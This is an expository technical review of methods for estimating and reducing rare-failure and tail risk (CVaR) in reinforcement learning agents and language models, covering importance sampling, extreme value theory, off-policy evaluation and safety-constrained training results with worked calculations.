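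Uesato and colleagues partly guarded against this by checking their estimates against as many as 20 million random episodes, and the assumption held well enough on these two tasks. The humanoid predictor also gave higher failure probabilities to poses unlike any in its training data. For other tasks, they suggest running a random test in parallel and using its result if it finds several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing. This works only for failures common enough to appear in the random test.

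*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to language models, with a deliberately less safe version of a model in place of a weaker agent. The researchers altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, then weighted each answer by its probability under the original model. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

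Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, measured how accurate the estimates are when the less safe version fails differently. They fine-tuned a model to write secure code, then made the less safe version by reversing the effect of that training so that insecure code became more common. In one task, the fine-tuned model failed about once in 8,000 attempts, but none of its known failing programs appeared in the sample from the less safe version. Two importance-sampling estimates were 1.3% and 1.6% of the true rate. On the six targets where the less safe version reproduced at least 94% of the known failures, the estimates were between 0.7 and 1.4 times the true rate. An evaluator cannot calculate in advance what percentage of failures the less safe version will reproduce, because that requires the large direct test that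 the method is meant to replace.

The paper's method measures how quickly failures become rarer as the model gets safer, and extrapolates from that trend. Its estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured failure rate for 37 of 41 targets, but one was only 12% of the measured rate.

### Sampling single steps instead of whole episodes

Some simulators can restart from any chosen state, so an evaluator need not start every episode from the beginning. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, work out which steps to sample to estimate CVaR most accurately. In each query, the evaluator places the agent in a state, has it take an action, and records the reward and next state. From many queries, the evaluator estimates the probabilities of the rewards and next states that follow each action, then calculates the whole return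 distribution.

The method starts with a small pilot test that samples all state-action pairs equally. It uses the results to estimate each pair's tail influence, which is how much the uncertainty about that pair's outcomes contributes to the uncertainty in the CVaR. It then divides most of the remaining queries in proportion to tail influence and spreads the rest evenly. If two pairs have influences of 1 and 3, an equal split of N queries gives a mean squared error of about

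1²/(N/2) + 3²/(N/2) = 20/N.

Giving them a quarter and three quarters of the queries reduces this to 16/N.

Bourigault and colleagues tested the method on a slippery version of CliffWalking, a small grid world with a cliff beside the path. With the same number of simulated steps, the mean squared error of the 10% CVaR estimate was 76% lower than with complete rollouts and 41% lower than when they sampled each pair according to how often the agent visits it. In an inventory-management task, the error was about 70% lower than with complete rollouts.

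In the language-model experiments, a model answered a multiple-choice question and then reviewed its own answer several times. The state was its latest answer and its stated confidence, which gave 91 possible prompts per question. With six calls per question and 400 queries per prompt, the basic method's error was 1.38 and 1.77 times that of an equal split for two of the six models. The pilot had missed rare but important outcomes, so the method gave too few queries to the prompts that led to them.

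A more cautious version, which averages the tail-influence shares with shares based on how often each prompt occurs, reduced the error to 5.6–9.3% of the error from an equal split. It was the most accurate method for five of the six models. On questions about financial reports, the results depended on the model. With three calls per question, complete rollouts remained better for Qwen3-4B. For Phi-4-mini with six calls, the cautious version had 29–64% of the error of complete rollouts.

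Focusing on the tail is sometimes unnecessary. Bourigault and colleagues prove that if returns below the maximum occur with a total probability less than α, then

CVaR_α = (mean − (1 − α) × maximum)/α.

For the rare-collapse policy, the CVaR at the 10% level is (990 − 0.9 × 1,000)/0.1 = 900. In such a case the CVaR changes only when the mean does, so the best way to sample for one is also the best for the other. This was true of many of the financial questions, where a version based on influence on the mean did as well or better.

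The method is hard to apply to Walker2D because it needs a finite list of states and Walker2D's observations are continuous. It also can't help when the evaluator has only a physical robot that has to start every episode from the beginning.

### Extrapolating beyond the worst observed loss

When α is very small, the average of the worst outcomes in a sample is unreliable because it uses so few values. *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (2021) develops a way to estimate CVaR using extreme value theory, which estimates the most extreme outcomes from less extreme ones.

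The trailing policy, whose shortfall below 1,000 is exponential with an average of 100, is a convenient example. In 1,000 episodes, the worst 0.1% is a single episode. The peaks-over-threshold method uses about 50 episodes instead:

1. Choose a threshold u that about 5% of shortfalls exceed, here 300.
2. Subtract u from each larger shortfall to get the excesses.
3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the excesses. It has a scale σ and a shape ξ. A positive ξ means a heavy tail, zero means an exponential tail, and a negative ξ means that losses have a fixed maximum.
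4. Calculate the CVaR of the shortfall from the fitted values, where s is the share of shortfalls above u divided by α:

CVaR = u + σ/(1 − ξ) × [1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ].

For ξ = 0, the formula becomes u + σ(1 + ln s). Here σ is 100 and s is 0.05/0.001 = 50, so the average shortfall in the worst 0.1% of episodes is about 791. That corresponds to a return of 209, which is the correct value.

The calculation is sensitive to ξ. If the fitted ξ were 0.2 instead of 0, with the same σ, the estimated return would fall to about −166. An error of that size is quite possible, since the standard error of ξ with 50 excesses is about 0.14. A lower threshold gives more excesses and a steadier fit, but the generalised Pareto distribution is guaranteed to be a good approximation only far out in the tail.

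The method also assumes that the worst losses continue the pattern of the milder ones, which is doubtful for a robot that either walks normally or falls. Suppose 1% of episodes earn 0 and the rest earn returns distributed uniformly between 990 and 1,010. If the sample contains no zeros, the fitted ξ will be near −1, which implies that no return can be much below 990. Extrapolation is therefore better suited to gradual tails than to separate clusters of failures.

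In *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) trained neural networks to minimise this estimate of CVaR. An earlier version of the method, in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (2024), adjusted the policy's parameters one at a time, which is too slow for large networks. In the new study, an agent traded a stock each day for 63 days to offset possible losses on an option. Rare upward jumps in the stock price could cause very large losses. One network minimised the average of the worst 0.1% of losses in the sample, and another minimised the extrapolated estimate.

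| Hedging loss | Sample CVaR | Extreme value theory |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary market paths, mean | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| Ordinary market paths, 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 |
| Extreme market paths, mean | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Extreme market paths, 95th percentile | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Extreme market paths, maximum | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The networks performed almost equally on 100,000 ordinary paths. On 3,000 extreme paths, those with the top 0.1% of option payoffs before any hedging, extrapolation reduced the mean loss by 43%. The advantage remained with training samples of 50,000 to 400,000 paths. The extreme paths are not necessarily the ones on which each agent did worst, so Pérez Mendoza and Godin caution against reading the result as a 43% reduction in overall risk.

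Their program also restricts ξ to zero or more. That is reasonable for market losses, but a walking robot's returns have a lower limit, which implies a ξ of zero or less. The same restriction could exaggerate the robot's worst losses.

For language models, Angell and colleagues apply extreme value theory across different queries, rather than repeated answers to one query, to predict the worst risk among untested queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) similarly forecasts how risk grows with the number of queries. These forecasts depend on the test queries resembling the ones users later send.

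### Using another policy's episodes

An evaluator may have a large record of episodes from an old policy and want to know how a new one would perform before running it. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues, in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, estimate the new policy's whole return distribution from such a record. They weight each episode by how much more or less likely the new policy was to take the recorded actions:

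weight = product over all steps of (new policy's probability of the action / old policy's probability of the action).

To estimate the probability that the new policy's return is at most x, the evaluator adds up the weights of all episodes with returns of at most x and divides by the total number of episodes. The evaluator can then calculate the CVaR or any other measure from the resulting distribution.

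Suppose an old delivery policy took a risky shortcut in 10% of 1,000 recorded episodes. Five of those 100 episodes ended in a crash with a return of 0, and no other episode did. A new policy would take the shortcut half the time. Each shortcut episode gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, so the estimated crash rate of the new policy is 5 × 5/1,000 = 2.5%.

The method requires the old policy's action probabilities, and the old policy must have had a reasonable chance of doing anything the new one might do. If it never took the shortcut, the record contains no information about crashes there. Long episodes also cause problems because the weights multiply at each step. If the new policy is 10% more likely to take each of 100 recorded actions, that episode's weight is about 14,000, and one such episode can dominate the estimate. The variance can grow exponentially with episode length, which makes the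 method unpromising for a 1,000-step walking task.

Chandak and colleagues also calculate confidence limits for the whole distribution of returns. They find limits on the probability of a return below each of several chosen values, then join these into a band that contains the true distribution with, for example, 95% confidence. The lower limit on CVaR is the lowest CVaR of any distribution that fits inside the band. In tests that included a simulator for diabetes treatment, the limits on CVaR and variance needed more data than those on the median to become narrow.

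## Whether the tail can be reduced without losing return

An agent that earns little in every episode has no left tail, so shortening the tail is useful only if the agent keeps its return. Once a policy has the highest possible mean, no change that improves its worst episodes can raise the mean. Trained policies rarely reach that maximum, and experiments have to show how much their tails can be shortened without lowering the mean.

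### Rejecting updates that lengthen the tail

Rahn and colleagues looked for small steps that would make a fragile policy more stable. Their procedure runs TD3 as usual but tests each update before keeping it:

1. Make N copies of the current policy, apply a different random update to each, and run each copy once. Calculate the 10% CVaR of the N returns.
2. Apply one newly proposed update to the current policy to get a candidate.
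3. Repeat the measurement with N random updates to the candidate.
4. Keep the candidate if its CVaR is at least 1 − δ times the current policy's, where δ is a small tolerance. Otherwise, restore the networks and the replay buffer to their earlier state.

When the robot with a single stride parameter θ is at θ = 0.91, one update in 20 makes it fall, so its post-update CVaR at the 10% level is (900 + 3,000)/2 = 1,950. The procedure rejects an update to 0.92 because it would double the risk of a fall and reduce the CVaR to 900. After an update to 0.90, no single further update can cause a fall, so the CVaR rises to 3,000 and the procedure keeps the change. All three policies earn 3,000 before any further update, so a test of their current returns would not distinguish them.

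Rahn and colleagues started from at least ten TD3 policies on each of the four Brax tasks and ran the procedure five times from each policy. Over 40 gradient steps, left-tail probability (LTP) fell more with rejection than under ordinary TD3. This comparison is necessary because a policy chosen for its long tail tends to become more typical anyway. Rahn and colleagues describe the returns as comparable, but their evidence is arrows on scatter plots, where a loss of a few percent would be hard to see. Forty steps are also a tiny part of a training run, so it is unclear whether the improvement would last.

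The acceptance rule has two weaknesses. It compares each candidate only with the current policy, not the original one, so small losses can accumulate. With δ = 5%, 40 accepted updates could in principle reduce the CVaR to 13% of its starting value. The rule also becomes stricter when CVaR is negative. If the current policy has a CVaR of −100, a candidate must improve it to at least −95 to be accepted.

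The larger obstacle is the number of rollouts, since every proposal takes 2N whether or not the procedure accepts it. The paper does not state N. If it was 1,000, as in most of the paper's measurements, 40 proposals would take 80,000 rollouts, or up to 80 million simulated steps, compared with one million steps for the original TD3 runs. On a physical robot, 80,000 rollouts of one minute each would take about eight weeks.

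### Penalising the skewness of predicted returns

Jabs and colleagues tried to get the same benefit without the extra rollouts. They gave PPO a critic that predicts 51 quantiles of the return, then changed the advantage (how much better an action turned out than average). In one version they subtracted a multiple of the predicted distribution's skewness:

new advantage = advantage − w × skewness of Z(s),

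where Z(s) is the predicted return from state s and w sets the strength of the penalty. The other version uses kurtosis in place of skewness. They trained each method with ten seeds for 60 million steps per run and measured the standard deviation of the post-update returns. They also reran the rejection procedure with PPO.

| Task | PPO | PPO with rejection | PPO with quantile critic | Critic and skewness penalty | Critic and kurtosis penalty |
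|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 94 | 98 | 77 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 370 | 313 | 288 | 413 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 234 | 142 | 58 |
| Walker2D | 799 | 643 | 1,246 | 227 | 196 |

The kurtosis penalty reduced the spread by 75% on Walker2D and Hopper and by 27% on Ant, but increased it by 56% on HalfCheetah. Rejection helped less on the same three tasks and also did worse than plain PPO on HalfCheetah. On Walker2D, the quantile critic alone made the spread much wider, so the penalty produced the improvement there. Jabs and colleagues report that returns stayed comparable.

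Their explanation is that the penalty helps where the ordinary critic tracks the returns poorly. That fits HalfCheetah, where the critic tracked them best. But the critic tracked returns about equally well on Hopper and Ant, and the penalty helped far more on Hopper.

The table measures spread, which is only indirect evidence about the left tail. If the mean post-update return is 3,000, Cantelli's inequality implies that at most 22% of updates give a return of 1,500 or less when the standard deviation is 799, and at most 1.7% when it is 196. But these are upper limits, and the actual rate could have been low even with the larger standard deviation. LTP or CVaR, calculated from the same returns, would have measured the tail directly.

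The printed formula also has the wrong sign for penalizing a left tail. It subtracts signed skewness, so negative skewness raises the advantage. With w = 0.1, a predicted distribution shaped like the rare-collapse policy's (skewness −9.85) would add almost 1 to the advantage, and one shaped like the rare-windfall policy's would subtract the same amount. The text describes a penalty on asymmetry in either direction, so the formula may be missing an absolute value, but the paper doesn't link to code that could confirm this. The kurtosis version avoids the problem because kurtosis is always positive, and it had the narrower spread on three of the four tasks.

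A further difficulty applies to both versions. The penalty depends on the state but not on the action, and PPO uses advantages to decide which actions to make more likely in a given state. Subtracting the same number b(s) from every action's advantage does not change how the actions compare. In the basic policy-gradient method, its average effect on the update is

Σ π(a|s) × ∇ log π(a|s) × b(s) = b(s) × ∇ Σ π(a|s) = 0,

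where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s and the sums run over all actions. The result is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. PPO clips its updates and usually rescales the advantages in each batch, so the cancellation is not exact and the penalty can still affect training. But it does not directly steer the policy away from actions that lead to lopsided returns. The narrower spread on Walker2D and Hopper may well be real, and the reason for it remains unclear.

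### Penalising variation in complete episodes

A more direct approach is to penalise variation in the returns the agent actually collects. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient*, compared nine such penalties. Each agent maximised

mean return − λ × variability of the return,

with a different measure of variability each time. The choice matters a great deal for rare failures, as five of the measures show on the example policies:

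| Measure of variability | Rare-collapse | Even-spread | Rare-windfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 9,900 | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Mean deviation (average distance from the mean) | 19.8 | 99.5 | 19.8 |
| Gini deviation (half the average gap between two random episodes) | 9.9 | 49.8 | 9.9 |
| Semi-standard deviation (counts only returns below the mean) | 99.0 | 70.4 | 9.9 |
| 5% CVaR deviation (mean minus CVaR) | 190 | 99.5 | 10 |

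Only the last two measures penalise the rare-collapse policy most. The mean and Gini deviations penalise the even-spread policy five times as heavily as the rare-collapse policy.

In the experiments, variance and its one-sided version made training unstable because they square large deviations. CVaR deviation and Gini deviation gave the most consistent results across a maze, a lunar-landing game and two simulated robots. But most of these tests created risk by adding zero-mean noise to the reward in part of the environment. Such noise spreads returns in both directions, so Gini deviation's good results there are weak evidence that it would suppress rare collapses.

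Caution can sometimes increase return. In one test, Luo and colleagues added heavy noise to HalfCheetah's reward whenever the robot was more than half a unit behind the origin. Seven of the nine penalties led to higher returns than PPO without a penalty. The robot earns its reward by running forward, which also takes it away from the noisy region. No penalty can improve on a policy that already maximises mean return, so ordinary PPO must have fallen short of the best policy, probably because the noise made learning harder.

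### Navigation: return disappears before the tail does

Safety costs are a harder test because reward and safety can conflict. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) studied Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In navigation tasks, the cost counts violations such as entering a hazard, and in locomotion tasks it counts steps above a speed limit. The cost budget was 25 per episode of up to 1,000 steps.

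Each finished policy ran for 100 episodes and counted as tail-safe if the average cost of its ten highest-cost episodes was no more than 25. That average, the 10% CVaR of the cost, is the tail cost in the tables below.

The first results came from five standard algorithms. Three are Lagrangian methods, which subtract a multiple of the cost from the objective and raise that multiple while the average cost exceeds the budget. The other two, CPO and FOCOPS, limit average cost in other ways.

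| Task | Algorithm | Return | Mean cost | Tail cost | Tail cost ÷ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
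| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

Across the nine entries, the worst tenth of episodes had costs 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Eight entries also exceeded the budget on average, so checking the mean would have caught them. Only CPO on PointGoal1 stayed within the budget on average but exceeded it in the tail, and its return was very low.

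Tetteh and Fleming then tried to force the tail down with four kinds of stronger constraint, in 38 training runs on PointGoal1 and PointButton1:

- Feasibility gating (13 runs) predicts from which states the agent can still avoid violations. The agent pursues reward in those states and safety everywhere else.
- Budget as state (4 runs) shows the agent how much of its cost budget remains and replaces the reward with a penalty once the budget has run out.
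- A tail-driven multiplier (12 runs) sets the weight on cost from an estimate of the tail over the ten latest training episodes.
- A quantile cost critic (9 runs) predicts the distribution of future cost for each action and penalises its upper end.

All four failed. As the penalty on cost grew, their return approached zero, but their tail cost stayed above about 130 on PointGoal1 and between 200 and 420 on PointButton1.

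The constrained agents on PointGoal1 lost their return and still did not learn a tail-safe policy, which is worse than a simple trade-off between safety and return. A tail-safe policy with no return probably exists, because a robot that never moved should incur no cost unless it started inside a hazard. Some of the failure therefore lies in the training methods, and these runs cannot show how much return a better method could have kept.

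### Locomotion: several methods succeed

The results on running and walking robots were much better. Here Tetteh and Fleming mainly used OQ-SAC, a version of SAC whose critics predict quantiles of the future cost. It penalises the average of the highest quarter of those quantiles and, during training, shifts its actions towards ones that might combine high reward with low cost. The table shows mean return and tail cost, averaged over seeds.

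| Task | OQ-SAC return | OQ-SAC tail cost | SAC-Lagrangian return | SAC-Lagrangian tail cost | PPO-Lagrangian return | PPO-Lagrangian tail cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 | 0 | 3,255 | 597 | 3,146 | 581 |
| Hopper | 877 | 1.0 | 1,164 | 97 | 517 | 18 |
| Ant | 2,656 | 0.9 | 2,909 | 6.1 | 171 | 15 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 | 10.7 | 1,273 | 6.8 | 551 | 54 |

OQ-SAC was tail-safe with every seed on the first three tasks and with four of five seeds on Walker2d. The fifth seed narrowly missed, at 28.3. On four navigation tasks, OQ-SAC had tail costs of 204 to 468 and returns below 5.

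OQ-SAC's success did not depend on its tail-aware penalty. When Tetteh and Fleming made it penalise average predicted cost instead, it remained tail-safe on HalfCheetah and Hopper, and its return on Hopper rose from 877 to 1,246. Ordinary Lagrangian methods could also be tail-safe if they were trained with a stricter cost budget than the real one. With a training budget of 5 instead of 25, PPO-Lagrangian was tail-safe on Hopper with a return of 1,319. On HalfCheetah, SAC-Lagrangian needed a training budget of 10, and its return was only 1,693. Each of these last two results comes from a single seed.

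Penalising the tail did not guarantee both a safe tail and a good return either. WCSAC, which penalises CVaR but assumes that costs follow a normal distribution, was tail-safe on HalfCheetah, with a return of 2,756, and on Ant, with a return of −683. On Hopper, its tail cost averaged 180.

"High return" in these results means high compared with other policies in the study, many of which were also subject to the speed limit. The three SAC-Lagrangian runs on HalfCheetah had a mean return of 3,255 and a standard deviation of 2,757, so at least one of them must have earned about 5,200 or more, presumably by running too fast. The safe policies earned much less than that run. Most of the difference is due to the speed limit itself, and eliminating the remaining violations added little.

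### Why the two kinds of task differ

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that a tail is controllable when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and high in return. In 200 further episodes, OQ-SAC stayed within the budget every time on HalfCheetah and 99.5% of the time on Walker2d. The median return of the safe episodes was above 2,900 in both environments. On PointGoal2, safe episodes earned almost no return. On PointButton1, some safe episodes earned a high return, but only 7% of all episodes were safe.

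Part of this explanation follows from the definition of tail safety. If ten or more of 100 episodes exceed the budget, the ten worst all exceed it, and so does their average. A tail-safe policy therefore needs at least 91 safe episodes out of 100, whatever the task. The return in those episodes is more informative, because it shows whether the agent can do its job while staying safe.

They also point to the shape of the cost distribution. Under SAC-Lagrangian, HalfCheetah episodes split into low-cost and high-cost groups, with 85 of 200 above ten times the budget. Costs on PointButton1 were more evenly spread, and only six episodes exceeded that level. It may be easier for an agent to avoid one distinct kind of bad episode than to reduce many different violations.

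The main weakness is that task type and cost structure varied together. Every task with a controllable tail was a locomotion task, and every task without one was a navigation task. A running robot can lower its cost by slowing down, whereas a navigating robot faces a new layout of hazards in each episode. Any of these differences could explain the results.

To separate them, Tetteh and Fleming varied the number of hazards within PointGoal1 and kept the method and its settings the same.

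| Hazards | Return | Safe episodes | Return in safe episodes | Tail cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 28.0 | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | −0.4 | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 27.4 | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 27.7 | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 4.9 | 397.2 |

More hazards meant a worse tail, apart from the odd result with two hazards. With one hazard the policy was close to tail-safe at full return, which fits the explanation. But no setting was tail-safe, and each row comes from a single training run. Counting safe episodes is also not enough, because only six of the two-hazard policy's episodes exceeded the budget, but their average cost must have been roughly 180 to 190. A stronger test would add a speed limit to a navigation task or hazards to a running task, which would change the cost structure while keeping the type of task the same.

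### Safe on average, over budget in the tail: 18 of 175

The pattern named in the title of Tetteh and Fleming's paper was rare among the standard algorithms they tested. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) provides a larger count, from seven methods trained on five navigation and locomotion tasks with five seeds each. Of the 175 final policies, 18 (about 10%) kept mean cost within the budget but had a CVaR of cost above it.

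The count depends heavily on the measure of the tail, which was the worst 5% of only 20 test episodes, or the single worst episode. The 18 policies are therefore those with an acceptable average and at least one episode over the limit, however slightly. On the other hand, a test of 20 episodes would usually miss a serious failure that occurs in 1% of episodes. The costs were also artificial: a small penalty for large actions, plus a spike whenever the observation vector exceeded a certain length. The study shows that the pattern occurs in practice, but the 10% figure should not be applied to other tasks.

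Hou and colleagues also propose BCPPO, which trains five cost critics and penalises actions on which they disagree. No other method had both a higher average return and a lower average tail cost than BCPPO on any of the tasks, but this does not rule out poor trade-offs. On Hopper, BCPPO earned 773 with a tail cost of 0.013 per step, while CPO earned 2,341 with 0.015. Both average tail costs were within the limit of 0.0159, so BCPPO earned two thirds less than CPO for a reduction that the limit did not require.

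Shorter training runs with and without the disagreement penalty gave mixed results. On the task Push1, the penalty reduced the tail cost from 0.550 to 0.515 but also reduced the return from 0.80 to 0.15. On Button1 it increased both. On Hopper it improved both, though returns varied so much between seeds (851 ± 1,160) that the improvement could easily be chance.

### The price of fewer lost missions

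When a safer policy does cost return, the two can be expressed as a price. Abdin (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, gives enough detail to calculate one. A simulated spacecraft starts beside one of five satellites and has 25 days to inspect as many of the others as it can reach. Each inspection is worth 1 to 4 points. Some targets are risky: an inspection there earns an extra 2.5 points if it succeeds but loses 8 points if it fails, which happens 15% of the time. For a target worth 2.5 points, the risky version has an expected value of

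0.85 × (2.5 + 2.5) − 0.15 × 8 = 3.05,

so an agent that maximises the mean should accept the gamble.

Abdin trained a version of DQN that predicts 200 quantiles of the return for each possible next target. The agent chooses the target for which the mean return minus λ times the variance is highest. A mission counts as lost if its total return is below zero.

| Policy | Mean return | Variance | 0.1-quantile of return | Lost missions |
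|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of target | 7.01 | 34.0 | −1.99 | 13.1% |
| λ = 0 (maximises the mean) | 8.96 | 42.3 | −1.21 | 12.9% |
| λ = 0.1 | 7.84 | 28.7 | 0.02 | 10.0% |
| λ = 0.3 | 6.66 | 20.2 | 2.42 | 7.5% |

The most cautious agent reduced lost missions from 12.9% to 7.5% and gave up about a quarter of the mean return. It earned slightly less than random choice but lost far fewer missions.

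Over 1,000 missions, that is 54 fewer losses for 2,300 fewer points, or about 43 points per loss avoided, which is nearly the expected return of five missions flown by the agent that maximises the mean. More caution also gives up more return per avoided loss, about 39 points when λ rises from 0 to 0.1 and about 47 when it rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The return already includes the 8-point penalty for each failed inspection, so giving up 43 points to avoid a loss makes sense only if a lost mission does at least 43 points of additional harm.

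Penalising variance worked here because only failed risky inspections could produce negative returns, so avoiding variance largely meant avoiding those failures. The cautious agent also gave up many of the highest returns, which came from risky inspections that succeeded.

Better training could not have removed the trade-off between mean and variance. The problem is small enough that Abdin could check every possible order of visits. The highest achievable mean was 9.60 with no limit on variance and 7.07 at the most cautious agent's variance. The policy with the highest mean at almost that variance lost 11.6% of missions. The agent lost 7.5%, about a third fewer, but its mean return was about 0.4 points lower. Abdin did not calculate the highest mean achievable at each loss rate, so a policy that loses equally few missions with a higher mean return may exist.
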